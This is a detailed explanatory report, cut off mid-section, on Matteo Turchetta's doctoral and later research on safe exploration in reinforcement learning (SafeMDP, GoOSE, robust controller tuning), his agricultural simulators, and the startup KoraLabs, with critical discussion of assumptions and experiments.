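# Matteo Turchetta and his doctoral research on safe exploration at ETH Zurich

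## Who is Matteo Turchetta, and what has he worked on?

Matteo Turchetta is a machine learning researcher who earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich in Andreas Krause's Learning and Adaptive Systems group. He became known for his work on safe exploration, the problem of how a machine that learns by trial and error can collect the data it needs without causing damage. After his doctorate he turned to agriculture, starting with research on simulated farms and breeding programs. He is now co-founder and chief technology officer of KoraLabs, a Zurich company that sells AI tools to agronomists.

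### The basic ideas

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transitions and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent needs a good policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

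Safe exploration means gathering data about an unknown environment without breaking a safety constraint. A program can lose a video game ten thousand times without harm, but a single fall down the stairs may damage a robot beyond repair.

Someone walking onto a frozen pond can measure the ice only where they stand. Thickness usually changes gradually, so a good reading is decent evidence about the ice one step away but almost no evidence about the far shore. A Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, quantifies this reasoning by giving a prediction $\mu(s)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(s)$ for every unvisited point $s$. A careful walker steps only where even the pessimistic estimate, $\mu(s)-\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$, is thick enough; a larger $\beta$ means more caution. Each new reading reduces the uncertainty nearby, and the area that passes this test, called the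 safe set, grows. But if a warm spring has cut a hole in otherwise sound ice, thickness changes abruptly there, and the walker can fall in.

### The doctorate, 2016 to 2021

Turchetta's doctorate ran from 26 September 2016 to 31 March 2021, according to *Safety and robustness in reinforcement learning*, his profile page at ELLIS, a pan-European network of AI researchers. Neither that page nor a short biography on the mathematics wiki of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU, 2018) lists an earlier degree, so his education before Zurich remains unconfirmed.

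Turchetta was publishing before his doctorate officially began. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, June 2016) presented SafeMDP, an algorithm that let a simulated Mars rover map unknown terrain without attempting slopes too steep for it. Turchetta is the first author, and the paper lists him at ETH Zurich without giving his position. It is unclear whether he wrote it as a student or as a member of staff.

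The Max Planck ETH Center for Learning Systems, a joint program of ETH Zurich and Germany's Max Planck Society, helped fund that first paper. By October 2018, NTNU described Turchetta as a PhD fellow of the center, supervised by Krause and particularly interested in robots.

ELLIS also records an exchange from 26 September 2018 to 26 September 2019. The best guess is that the host was Sebastian Trimpe, who then led a group on intelligent control at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Stuttgart. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (Turchetta, Krause and Trimpe, 2019) appeared in October 2019, a month after the exchange ended. It reports experiments on a balancing pendulum, with support from the Max Planck Society and from Cyber Valley, a research cluster around Stuttgart and Tübingen. But the paper gives Turchetta's Zurich address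 and does not mention an exchange.

Krause co-authored all but one of the twelve conference papers and four journal articles listed up to 2025 on Turchetta's page in dblp, the standard computer science bibliography. The exception is GoSafe, a 2021 robotics paper with Trimpe's group. Seven of the twelve conference papers appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

Felix Berkenkamp, a doctoral student in the same group, was Turchetta's closest early collaborator. The two wrote four conference papers together between 2016 and 2019, two with Turchetta as first author. In the acknowledgments of his thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berkenkamp thanks his co-authors, and Turchetta in particular, for involvement in large parts of the work.

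Berkenkamp's introduction also helps explain the scope of their work. Following a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues on practical problems in AI safety, he separates two sources of unsafe behavior. In the first, the designers can state exactly what counts as safe, but nobody knows the environment well enough to predict which actions will be unsafe. In the second, the designers have given the agent the wrong objective, so it would misbehave even with a perfect model of the world. Berkenkamp focused on the first problem because it is easier to analyze. His example is a flying robot that begins by hovering, then flies slowly enough to stop for any obstacle, and speeds up only after it has learned how it handles.

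In most of his research, Turchetta takes the safety rule as given and studies how an agent can obey it without knowing in advance which actions would break it. In at least one paper, written in 2021 with David Lindner and others, he instead studied how an agent can learn what the reward should be.

His thesis came out in 2021 as *Safety and Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. Its subject is learners that do harm because they have little data and therefore a poor model of the world. The thesis covers safe exploration and also distributional shift, which is a difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use. It has four parts:

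- Turchetta takes measures of robustness from linear control theory and estimates them from experiments alone, without a model of the machine. He tries the resulting controllers on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright.
- He gives an algorithm for safe exploration with a goal in view, along with proofs of safety and of completeness, the guarantee that the algorithm eventually finds everything it can safely reach, up to a stated accuracy. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, had already published the central idea, which is to enlarge the safe set only where the task calls for it.
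- He extends that algorithm to adaptive control, where outside conditions keep changing, and runs it on a rotational axis drive.
- He sets out a way to feed prior knowledge into safe exploration, so that the designer no longer has to assume, for example, that safety varies smoothly from one situation to the next.

The fourth part matches a project with Microsoft. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) describes a teacher program that rescues a learner whenever it enters a dangerous state, and that learns from many learners when to use each kind of rescue. Turchetta notes in a footnote that he did part of the work while at Microsoft Research in Redmond, but he gives no dates and does not call the stay an internship. Three of his four co-authors, Andrey Kolobov, Shital Shah and Alekh Agarwal, worked there. Agarwal has had a much smaller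 role in Turchetta's career than Krause or Berkenkamp, since he and Turchetta have written only this paper together.

### Crops and breeding

After his doctorate, Turchetta stayed at ETH Zurich but changed subject. He and Luca Corinzia held a postdoc there in AI for agriculture, according to the company profile on startup.ch, a directory of Swiss startups. They already knew each other, as Corinzia is thanked for comments in the 2020 paper. Between 2022 and 2024 they released three works together, all with Krause and Joachim Buhmann of ETH Zurich.

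*Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym* (Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues, 2022) applies reinforcement learning to farm management. Reinforcement learning needs far more trials than any farmer has seasons, so researchers train on crop growth models, programs that compute how a plant responds to soil, weather and treatment. Earlier studies simulated one crop for one year and taught the learner one practice, such as when to fertilize. They left out much of what makes farming hard, because what a farmer grows and spreads this year changes the soil for the next. CyclesGym is a training environment built on Cycles, a growth model that covers many years and many crops. Users can substitute their own rewards, observations and weather. The team's main result, from multi-year case studies on nitrogen fertilizer and crop choice, is that reinforcement learning can serve as a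 planning tool over several seasons. The studies took place in the simulator, so they provide only indirect evidence about real fields.

ChromaX (2023) does a similar job for plant breeding, but it is a simulator with no learning method of its own. It computes how the genes of two parents mix in their offspring, estimates each plant's breeding value from its genome, and selects the plants to keep. It runs these calculations in parallel on graphics processors and, according to KoraLabs' software documentation, *ChromaX*, is up to 100 times faster than existing tools on standard hardware. Speed matters because a learning algorithm needs millions of breeding cycles, and a real cycle can take years.

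Younis, Corinzia and colleagues (2024), with Turchetta as last author, use the simulator this way in *Breeding Programs Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a breeding program as an MDP. The state is the set of genomes in the current population, an action is a choice of which plants to cross, and the transition is the biological shuffling of genes. In the main experiment, each run starts with 200 maize plants drawn from real genetic data. A neural network scores every plant, and the simulator makes ten random crosses among the 20 highest-scoring plants, with 20 offspring per cross, which brings the population back to 200. This repeats for ten generations. The learner receives a reward only at the end, equal to the estimated trait of the best plant.

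The trait is the volume of the shoot's growing tip, a stand-in for yield, and a linear formula supplies the estimate:

$$\hat{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,(g_{i,1}+g_{i,2})$$

Here $g_{i,1}$ and $g_{i,2}$ are 0 or 1 depending on which variant the plant carries at genetic marker $i$ on each of its two chromosome sets, $w_i$ is a weight fitted to real data, and $m$ is 1,000 in this experiment. Standard genomic selection keeps only the plants with the highest $\hat{y}$ in each generation. This is shortsighted because the top plants may all carry the same good variants, so crossing them would gain little, while a mediocre plant with a rare useful variant is discarded. A learner that optimizes for the tenth generation can keep such a plant.

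Training was difficult because it was hard to determine from a reward after ten generations which early choices had been good. Younis and colleagues started with three-generation programs and gradually lengthened them. After seven million simulated generations, which took about a day on one graphics card, the learned score outperformed standard genomic selection by roughly 6%, averaged over 100 trials.

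The 6% margin is respectable, but the same linear formula supplies both the training reward and the final score, so the result holds only as far as the formula predicts real plants, and the formula ignores interactions between genes. The margin is also over the shortsighted method, not over the farsighted scores that breeding researchers already had, such as the optimal haploid value, which Younis and colleagues cite as resting on the same intuition. They also warn that performance could fall considerably between simulation and reality.

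This turn is odd given the thesis, which starts from the complaint that most successes of reinforcement learning happened in simulators, where bad actions hurt nobody. The agricultural papers use simulators again. A ruined harvest there does no harm, so safe exploration is hardly an issue during training. The problem of distributional shift does carry over, since a policy trained on simulated maize would have to work on real maize.

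He continued to do some work on safe exploration and related problems. dblp lists him as a co-author of a 2022 paper on teams of agents that spread out over an area under safety constraints, a 2023 article on safe optimization of robot controllers, and a 2025 article on safe exploration of nonlinear systems. A younger colleague is first author on each.

### KoraLabs

According to KoraLabs, Turchetta and Corinzia founded the company in January 2024. Turchetta is chief technology officer and Corinzia is chief executive. Almost all public information about the company comes from the company itself, mostly from documents meant to attract customers or funding.

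KoraLabs' product has changed since the company started. Startup.ch describes it as a recommendation system for makers of seed, fertilizer and crop protection products. These companies run field trials for years, and KoraLabs proposed to distill the results into advice for their scientists, their sales advisers and eventually the growers. By late 2025 the firm had made what its pitch deck, *The genAI platform for Agronomists*, calls a "copilot pivot". In the deck, the customers are agronomists who advise farmers and have too many separate tools, and the product is a chat assistant that combines those tools.

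The most recent description, from January 2026, is DeepTech Investor Summit's *KoraLabs*, the company's entry for an investors' meeting. The assistant answers questions, drafts field plans and writes reports, drawing on weather, satellite images, soil data, crop history, regulations, product sheets and WhatsApp conversations with farmers. It uses the company's own models, trained on agronomic data, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. None of these descriptions mentions reinforcement learning or safe exploration.

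KoraLabs claims that its assistant beats general-purpose language models on agronomic questions, even when those models can search the web. A supporting chart in its deck grades questions about fertilizers as easy, seed as medium and crop protection as hard. The rivals include Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. On hard questions, the company advertises better accuracy and answers up to five times faster. The result is hard to judge because the deck omits who wrote the questions and how many there were. The rival models also date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

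The business was still very small then. The deck lists annual recurring revenue of 10,000, presumably in dollars, with another 70,000 "softly committed". It prices the assistant at $1,200 a year for an independent adviser and $2,400 per adviser, plus setup fees, for a company. KoraLabs was trying to raise $1.1 million by the end of 2025 and had secured $255,000. At the January meeting it was seeking $1.2 million and reported enterprise customers in Germany, Italy and Switzerland.

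### What he has said about safety

Turchetta's public statements on safety are few and technical. On his ELLIS profile page, he writes that many real applications have constraints that an agent must never violate, and that he combines control theory with machine learning to build "provably safe learning agents". "Provably" has a specific meaning in his papers. The proof for SafeMDP, for instance, shows that the agent avoids unsafe states with a probability that the designer can set in advance, provided that the safety measure is as smooth as the designer assumes. If the measure changes more abruptly than that, the guarantee does not apply.

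Turchetta and his colleagues acknowledged this themselves in their 2020 paper, which opens with the objection that such probabilistic guarantees and the smoothness assumptions behind them are not viable in many settings of interest. Their example is autonomous driving, where a tiny change at the controls can decide between a safe pass and a collision. Their replacement method also comes with proofs, but these assume that someone can supply rescue mechanisms that work.

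The same paper includes a broader impact statement, which NeurIPS required that year, though this one is short even for such statements. Turchetta and his four co-authors write that reinforcement learning could bring society significant benefits, that in many domains it must avoid harmful side effects both while learning and in use, and that their work may bring it closer to high-stakes applications. They acknowledge that any technology this general could be misused, but add, "we refrain from speculating further."

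A search for Turchetta's name found no interview or talk on the risks of advanced AI, and his papers give no basis for attributing a view on the subject to him.

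## How can a learner explore without taking an unsafe action?

A learner can avoid unsafe actions if it starts somewhere safe, enters only places that its measurements already show to be safe, and always keeps a way back. SafeMDP, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2016, turns these rules into an algorithm with a proof of safety. Its 2019 successor, GoOSE, explores only where a task requires it and so needs far fewer measurements. Both proofs rest on strong assumptions, and later researchers have loosened some of them.

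### How SafeMDP works

SafeMDP works on a finite set of states, such as the cells of a map, and the learner knows in advance where each action leads. It does not know the safety function $q$, which assigns a number to every state. A state is safe if $q(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. On the frozen pond, $q$ is the thickness of the ice and $h$ is the thickness needed to carry a person. The learner has to visit a state to measure $q$ there, and each measurement is noisy. It also needs a starting set of states already known to be safe.

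After each measurement, a Gaussian process gives every state a confidence interval:

$$\mu(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s)$$

The lower end, $l(s)$, is a pessimistic estimate, and the upper end, $u(s)$, is an optimistic one. SafeMDP intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the bounds can only tighten and the safe set never shrinks.

A new state joins the safe set only if it passes three tests:

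- It must be safe even on the pessimistic estimate. The designer supplies a constant $L$, the fastest rate at which $q$ can change with distance. If a state $s'$ in the safe set has the lower bound $l(s')$, then $q$ at a distance $d$ from $s'$ is at least $l(s')-Ld$. The new state passes if this number is at least $h$.
- It must be reachable, meaning that a single action leads to it from the safe set.
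- It must have a safe way back to the safe set, through states that also pass the safety test. The way back may take many steps.

A peer reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues asked why a learner needs a way back if it is always in a safe state. It needs one because it can get stuck somewhere safe. For example, a crater's floor may be flat and harmless, but if every slope out is too steep, a rover that drives in will never explore anything else.

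The idea of a safe return comes from *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel. They defined exploration as safe if the learner can still get back with a chosen probability. They showed that finding the best safe policy is NP-hard in general, so no fast exact method is known. Their approximation solves a large optimization problem at every step. SafeMDP needs less computation because it separates the question of which states are safe from that of which states connect to each other.

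The learner must also decide where to measure next. Most measurements deep inside the safe set would not enlarge it, so SafeMDP considers only states where a result equal to the optimistic estimate $u(s)$ would let at least one new state pass the safety test. Among these it picks the state with the widest interval, since a noisy measurement is most informative there. The learner then takes the shortest safe path to that state and measures. The cycle ends when no state could enlarge the safe set, or when every state that could has an interval narrower than a chosen accuracy $\epsilon$. This method reduces the number of measurements but not the distance traveled, because the most uncertain state may lie at the opposite end of the map.

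### What the theorem guarantees

The designer sets the probability of staying safe, $1-\delta$, in advance, and it applies to the learner's entire run rather than to each step. Turchetta and colleagues also prove completeness. After a finite number of measurements, and with the same probability, the safe set contains every state that a learner could safely reach if it knew $q$ only to within $\epsilon$. It contains no state that is unsafe or that the learner cannot reach safely. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of the safely reachable area and with $1/\epsilon^2$, so greater accuracy quickly requires many more measurements.

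The safety proof is a short induction. If every state in the safe set is safe and every interval contains the true value, then any new state is also safe, because it enters the set only if the worst possible drop from a known state still leaves it at or above $h$. An unsafe state can enter only if an interval misses the true value.

The intervals are reliable only if $q$ is not too rough. The proof measures roughness by a norm, a number that depends on the Gaussian process's kernel. The kernel is the formula that sets how much a measurement at one point reveals about another. The designer must know the constant $L$ and an upper bound $B$ on the square of the norm. The noise must be bounded, the starting states must be safe and connected to one another, and the actions must have known and certain outcomes.

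The theorem then prescribes how wide to make the intervals:

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $t$ counts the measurements, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about $q$. The prescribed $\beta$ is extremely cautious. For a failure probability of 1%, and with $\gamma_t$ set to 1 for illustration, $\sqrt{\beta}$ is already about 171 at the first measurement. The intervals would then reach about 171 standard deviations in each direction, and the learner could certify almost nothing as safe.

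### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a model of Martian terrain built from satellite images and divided into one-meter cells. The Mars Science Laboratory rover can climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. They defined safety for each step between two cells rather than for individual cells. The safety function is the height of the current cell minus the height of the next, so uphill steps have negative values, and the threshold is $h=-\tan 25^\circ\approx-0.466$ meters per one-meter step.

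In the experiment $\beta$ was 2, so the lower bound lies about 1.414 standard deviations below the prediction. Take two invented predictions for an uphill step, both with a mean of −0.20 meters:

- With a standard deviation of 0.10, the lower bound is $-0.20-1.414\times0.10\approx-0.341$. This is above −0.466, so the step passes the safety test.
- With a standard deviation of 0.20, the lower bound is about −0.483, and the step fails.

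The expected slope is the same in both cases and well within the rover's ability, but in the second case the estimate is still too uncertain. A nearby measurement could reduce the uncertainty enough for the step to pass the safety check.

The test area measured 120 by 70 meters, with a hill too steep to climb in one corner and a crater in another. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. The four alternatives all did worse:

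- A version without the return test soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
- A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe step.
- Random exploration also attempted an unsafe step, after covering some ground.
- A version that measured the most uncertain safe step, whether or not it could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

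Most of the alternatives in these comparisons are SafeMDP with a part removed, so the results show that each part matters but not that SafeMDP beats other methods. Two reviewers objected to the lack of a comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel, although the experiment borrowed their Martian setting.

The experiment also did not test the algorithm the theorem describes. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 2, far below the prescribed value, which they said aims for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. If the Gaussian process is accurate, a step that barely passes still has about an 8% chance of being steeper than 25 degrees, although the margin up to 30 degrees offsets much of that risk. They also applied the threshold directly to the Gaussian process's interval for each new step and used $L$ only to pick the states worth measuring.

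They also acknowledge that the Gaussian process needed tuning to be both safe and useful at this resolution. One reviewer asked how to choose these settings for unseen terrain, and how sensitive safety was to a bad choice. The experiment covered only one site and leaves both questions open.

### GoOSE: exploring only where the task requires it

SafeMDP maps everything it can safely reach, but someone who only wants to cross the pond to a hut does not need to know the ice in every cove. The same unnecessary exploration occurs in Bayesian optimization, which uses a probabilistic model to search for the best input of an unknown function with few evaluations. SafeMDP took its method for expanding the safe set from SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for that problem, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) calls SafeOpt's expansion "undirected". In one example from the 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues,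 an algorithm similar to SafeOpt takes many measurements near the limit of safety even though the best input is already known to be safe.

GoOSE, short for goal-oriented safe exploration, leaves the goal to a separate algorithm that need not know anything about safety. This can be any existing method for the task, and Turchetta and colleagues call it the oracle. GoOSE itself maintains two sets. The pessimistic set contains what the data certify as safe, with a way there and back. The optimistic set contains everything that could still turn out to be safe. The procedure runs as follows:

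1. The oracle proposes a point from the optimistic set.
2. If the point is also in the pessimistic set, the learner goes ahead and tries it.
3. Otherwise, GoOSE ranks the points of uncertain safety by how useful they are for settling the proposal. On a map, it can favor those on the cheapest plausible route to the goal.
4. It takes the highest-ranked points that a safe measurement could help certify, and measures at the most uncertain safe point that could do so.
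5. It repeats this until the proposal either becomes safe or drops out of the optimistic set, in which case the oracle has to propose something else.

If the ranking treats all points alike, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does, but it enlarges the safe set faster. In a chain of $m$ states where each state's lower bound guarantees that the next is safe, GoOSE certifies the whole chain in one iteration, while SafeMDP needs $m-1$ because it extends the safe set by only one step at a time.

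GoOSE has the same kind of safety guarantee as SafeMDP. In the worst case it also explores everything, and the bound on its measurements takes the same form, but it does so only if the oracle's proposals require it. A corollary shows that an oracle that always makes the same proposal from the same data ends up trying the same points as if it had been given a suitable safe set at the start. The oracle's own guarantees therefore still hold, apart from the extra safety measurements.

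On 800 synthetic maps, GoOSE needed about 2.5 times fewer measurements than SafeMDP. Turchetta and colleagues then set 64 navigation tasks on maps from 16 places on Mars, this time with ten-meter cells. GoOSE needed 30.0% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first path to the goal. Its exploration cost was 12.7% of SafeMDP's, and its computing time per iteration was 37.8% of SafeMDP's. GoOSE was bound to have some advantage because SafeMDP cannot take a goal into account.

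SEO, a 2018 method that does consider the goal, is more competitive with GoOSE than SafeMDP is. It needed slightly more measurements than GoOSE, at 38.4% of SafeMDP's, and more than five times SafeMDP's computing time. But its exploration cost was only 0.7% of SafeMDP's, far below GoOSE's. That might be reason enough to choose SEO for a rover whose wheels wear out. GoOSE, unlike SEO, is guaranteed to eventually find the shortest safe path if one exists.

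These experiments also departed from the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 3 and did not use $L$, which they say is hard to estimate for an unknown function. They also tuned the Gaussian process for each site with 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map. A real rover could get such data from satellite images, as they suggest, but a robot in a collapsed building could not.

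### How realistic are the assumptions?

#### Known and certain outcomes

SafeMDP and GoOSE both assume that an action always has the same, known result. In the Mars experiment, the rover always arrives in the next cell unless the slope is too steep. Turchetta and colleagues argue in the 2016 paper that the unknown safety function captures uncertainty about the environment. This covers unknown terrain, but not a wheel that slips on loose sand and sends the rover somewhere else.

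Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, drop both parts of the assumption. Their learner does not know how the system moves, and random disturbances such as wind affect its motion. From repeated trials, the learner estimates how the system will move under a given control plan, how likely it is to be in the safe region at each moment, and how likely it is to end where someone can reset it. The learner tries a new plan only if pessimistic estimates of both probabilities are high enough.

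The method requires a known safe plan, a reliable way to reset the system, smooth dynamics, and known bounds on the roughness of the safety and reset functions. Its guarantee limits the chance of being outside the safe region at any single moment, but the chance of leaving that region at some point during a trial can be higher.

In a two-dimensional simulation, Brogat-Motte and colleagues found that limiting risk during exploration made the learner's predictions of safety much less accurate. They tested its predicted probabilities on 1,000 plans. With no safety limit during exploration, the mean squared error was 0.002. When the learner could accept at most a 10% chance of being unsafe, the error was 0.70, which is very large for values between 0 and 1. These errors are mostly harmless because the method's estimate of safety falls toward zero far from its data.

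Others had already worked on the case where an action's outcome is unknown but not random. Biyik, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Transition Models*, guarantee safety with certainty rather than high probability, but assume measurements without noise. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents an algorithm that improves its model of the environment and enlarges its safe zone together until the two reach an equilibrium. The algorithm violated no constraints on classic control tasks, though these are much simpler than driving across Mars.

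#### Smoothness

One of the 2016 reviewers pointed out that safety is often not smooth. A robot arm is safe until it hits an obstacle or reaches the limit of a joint, and no finite $L$ describes such a jump. This is the most serious objection, because the learner would then be confident where it should be careful, as at the hole in the pond's ice.

The recent successors have not solved this problem. Brogat-Motte and colleagues leave abrupt dynamics to future work, and the other two methods from 2025 and 2026 described below also need some form of smoothness. Turchetta's 2020 method does not assume smoothness and instead adds a supervisor that can rescue the learner.

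#### A known bound on roughness

Even where safety is smooth, the designer has to specify how smooth it is. The same reviewer doubted that SafeMDP would be of much practical use because designers rarely know $L$, and a very cautious value makes exploration slow. The norm bound $B$ is even harder to guess. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) call knowing such a bound "highly unrealistic". They use a small example to show that too low a guess can produce intervals that miss the true function, which can lead to an unsafe experiment. Too high a guess can end the exploration early.

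Tokmak and colleagues estimate the bound from data instead. Their algorithm generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far, computes how rough each one is, and sets the bound near the top of the range of roughness values. A neural network's estimate can raise the bound further, but the proof does not depend on that estimate. They tested the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum.

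The proof needs a new assumption, that the true function's roughness comes from the same probability distribution as the random functions' roughness. This is easier to accept than a guessed number but just as hard to check. The method is for Bayesian optimization, where the learner can try any certified setting next, so it doesn't need SafeMDP's tests of reachability and return.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) stays much closer to SafeMDP. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps SafeMDP's three tests but replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The designer no longer needs the norm bound but still has to know $L$. The method is also much faster, because the computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, while CoLSafe-MDP only adjusts running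 totals for nearby cells.

CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds on a 40 by 40 map of Martian terrain, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, a 2020 method based on Gaussian processes. CoLSafe-MDP never broke the constraint, while SNO-MDP broke it once. But CoLSafe-MDP needs more measurements, which may matter more for a rover than computing time.

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 against 674. The larger figure cannot be a count of cells on this map, which has only 1,600, about a sixth of them unsafe. The team also used the same value of $L$ for Mars as for their randomly generated maps. The speed advantage is still plausible because it follows from how the method works, but the experiment is weak evidence that a designer could choose $L$ well for new terrain.

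#### A safe start

SafeMDP can begin from a single safe state, provided that some action leads back to it. Brogat-Motte and colleagues, Tokmak and colleagues, and Murali and colleagues keep some version of this requirement, because without it even the first action could be unsafe. A rover that has landed on level ground can meet it easily, but a drone needs a controller that can already keep it in the air.

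## Did the methods work on changing systems and real machines?

The methods worked on the few machines that Turchetta and his co-authors tried, which were a pendulum, an industrial drive and a robot arm. But on the pendulum and the drive, they tuned only two to four numbers in a controller, and the papers that prove the most about exploration tested their algorithms only in simulation. Turchetta was first author of one pendulum study and shared first authorship of the drive study. Colleagues led the other papers.

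### From grid cells to continuous motion

SafeMDP's rover drives to a cell and stops there. Most machines have momentum, so a pendulum at a harmless angle may already be moving too fast to stop in time. For these machines, whether a state is safe depends on what the controller does next.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), which Turchetta co-wrote with Berkenkamp, Schoellig and others, defines safety as the ability to return to a goal state, such as standing upright. A policy's region of attraction is the set of states from which it can do this. The method finds this region using a Lyapunov function $v$, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, like the height of a marble above the bottom of a bowl. If every step lowers $v$ wherever $v$ is below some level, a system that starts below that level stays below it and must end up at the goal.

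The learner has only a rough model of how the system moves, so a Gaussian process gives it a confidence interval for the value of $v$ after the next step. A state $x$ with action $a$ passes if even the upper end of that interval, $u(x,a)$, is low enough:

$$u(x,a) < v(x) - L\tau$$

The computer can check this only on a grid of states. The margin $L\tau$ covers the states between grid points. Here $\tau$ is the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point, and $L$ limits how fast the change in $v$ can vary. The learner then tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those that would keep it inside the region, improves its model and policy, and recomputes the region.

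Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that the estimated region lies inside the true one with a probability chosen in advance. They also proved that an idealized version of the algorithm explores as far as the given Lyapunov function allows, up to a stated accuracy. That version requires solving an optimization problem that is intractable in general, so the practical version retains the safety guarantee but not the exploration guarantee.

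They ran the practical version only on a simulated pendulum. The starting model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, a small neural network could stabilize the pendulum over a larger region than the starting policy, and the pendulum never fell. A pendulum has two state variables, an angle and a speed, but an arm with seven joints has at least fourteen, and a grid over fourteen dimensions is far too large to check.

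*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018), which Turchetta also co-authored, avoids that grid. Its algorithm, SafeMPC, plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. For each step it computes an ellipsoid that contains the next state with high probability. It predicts the following step from the whole ellipsoid, so the uncertainty accumulates. A plan must keep every ellipsoid within the constraints and end inside a small region where a known backup controller works. If the algorithm finds no such plan at the next step, the machine finishes the previous plan and switches to the backup controller.

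SafeMPC always has an escape route, which gives a short proof that the system stays safe for the whole run with the chosen probability. There is no matching proof that SafeMPC explores everything it safely could. Koller and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable backup controller and region are hard to find for general systems.

Their experiments also used a simulated pendulum, and compared SafeMPC only with variants of itself. The learner gathered the most information when it planned four steps ahead. With one step it could barely leave the backup region, and with five the accumulated uncertainty made it too cautious. A longer follow-up, *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), added a reward for the learner to pursue and a second test system, a cart that balances a pole.

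### Balancing a pendulum in new conditions

Turchetta's 2019 study with Krause and Trimpe was his first on hardware. On a small Furuta pendulum, the learner tuned four numbers that set the motor voltage from the measured angles and speeds. The study deals with distributional shift rather than safe exploration, so the method does not stop the pendulum from falling during training.

The controller that scores best in training may fail after even a slight change. Control engineers therefore look at stability margins. The gain margin is how much weaker or stronger the control signal can get before the system becomes unstable, and the delay margin is how late the signal can arrive. Engineers normally calculate both from equations of motion.

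Turchetta and colleagues measured them by experiment instead. They started the rod near upright, multiplied the controller's commands by a factor such as 0.5, and watched for five seconds. A trial counted as stable if, during the last second, the rod stayed within 4 degrees of vertical and the arm within 8 degrees of its target. A controller had to pass five trials at each setting. A larger disturbance only brings a stable system closer to instability, so a binary search can find the limit among sixteen settings by testing about four. The error of this estimate has no guaranteed bound.

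Bayesian optimization then searches for controllers that no other controller beats on performance without having a worse margin, or on margin without performing worse. The researchers chose one of these near the bend of the trade-off curve. The baseline was ordinary Bayesian optimization, which optimizes only performance.

In the main experiment, they trained five controllers per method in simulation and ran each one on the real pendulum five times in each of four conditions. A run failed if the rod tilted more than 20 degrees. Each entry in the table gives the share of 25 runs that failed.

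| Condition on the real pendulum | Performance only | With delay margin | With gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | 80% | 32% | 0% |
| Noise in the motor voltage | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Noise in the angle readings | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 grams added to the pendulum | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Zero failures in 100 runs is a large improvement on the baseline's 85, but the choice of margin mattered almost as much as the decision to use one. Controllers chosen for their delay margin still failed in 21 of 25 runs when the pendulum was two grams heavier. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that the gain margin worked better because it is less noisy to estimate, but an engineer with a different machine could not know that in advance.

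They also trained directly on the hardware, with 70 iterations of the search. With 9 grams added, and again with 10 grams and 8 extra centimeters of length, the baseline controller failed in all ten runs and the robust one in none. Neither failed with 5 grams added, even when motor and sensor noise was added too. But in that test with noise, the robust controller had the lower average reward, −0.366 against −0.259, which contradicts the paper's statement that it did consistently better. They trained only one controller per method, so the gap at 9 and 10 grams could be partly due to luck in training.

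### Retuning a drive while it runs

The original GoOSE assumes that conditions stay the same. *Safe and Efficient Model-free Adaptive Control via Bayesian Optimization* (König, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to a rotational axis drive, a motor that turns to precise angles in machines such as those used in the semiconductor industry. The learner adjusts three controller settings to reduce the average position error while keeping vibration and the largest position error below fixed limits. A new load or a worn part can change which settings meet those limits.

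Their solution is to give the Gaussian process an extra input, the task parameter $\tau$, which describes the current conditions. The kernel multiplies two measures of similarity:

$$k\big((x,\tau),(x',\tau')\big)=k_\tau(\tau,\tau')\,k(x,x')$$

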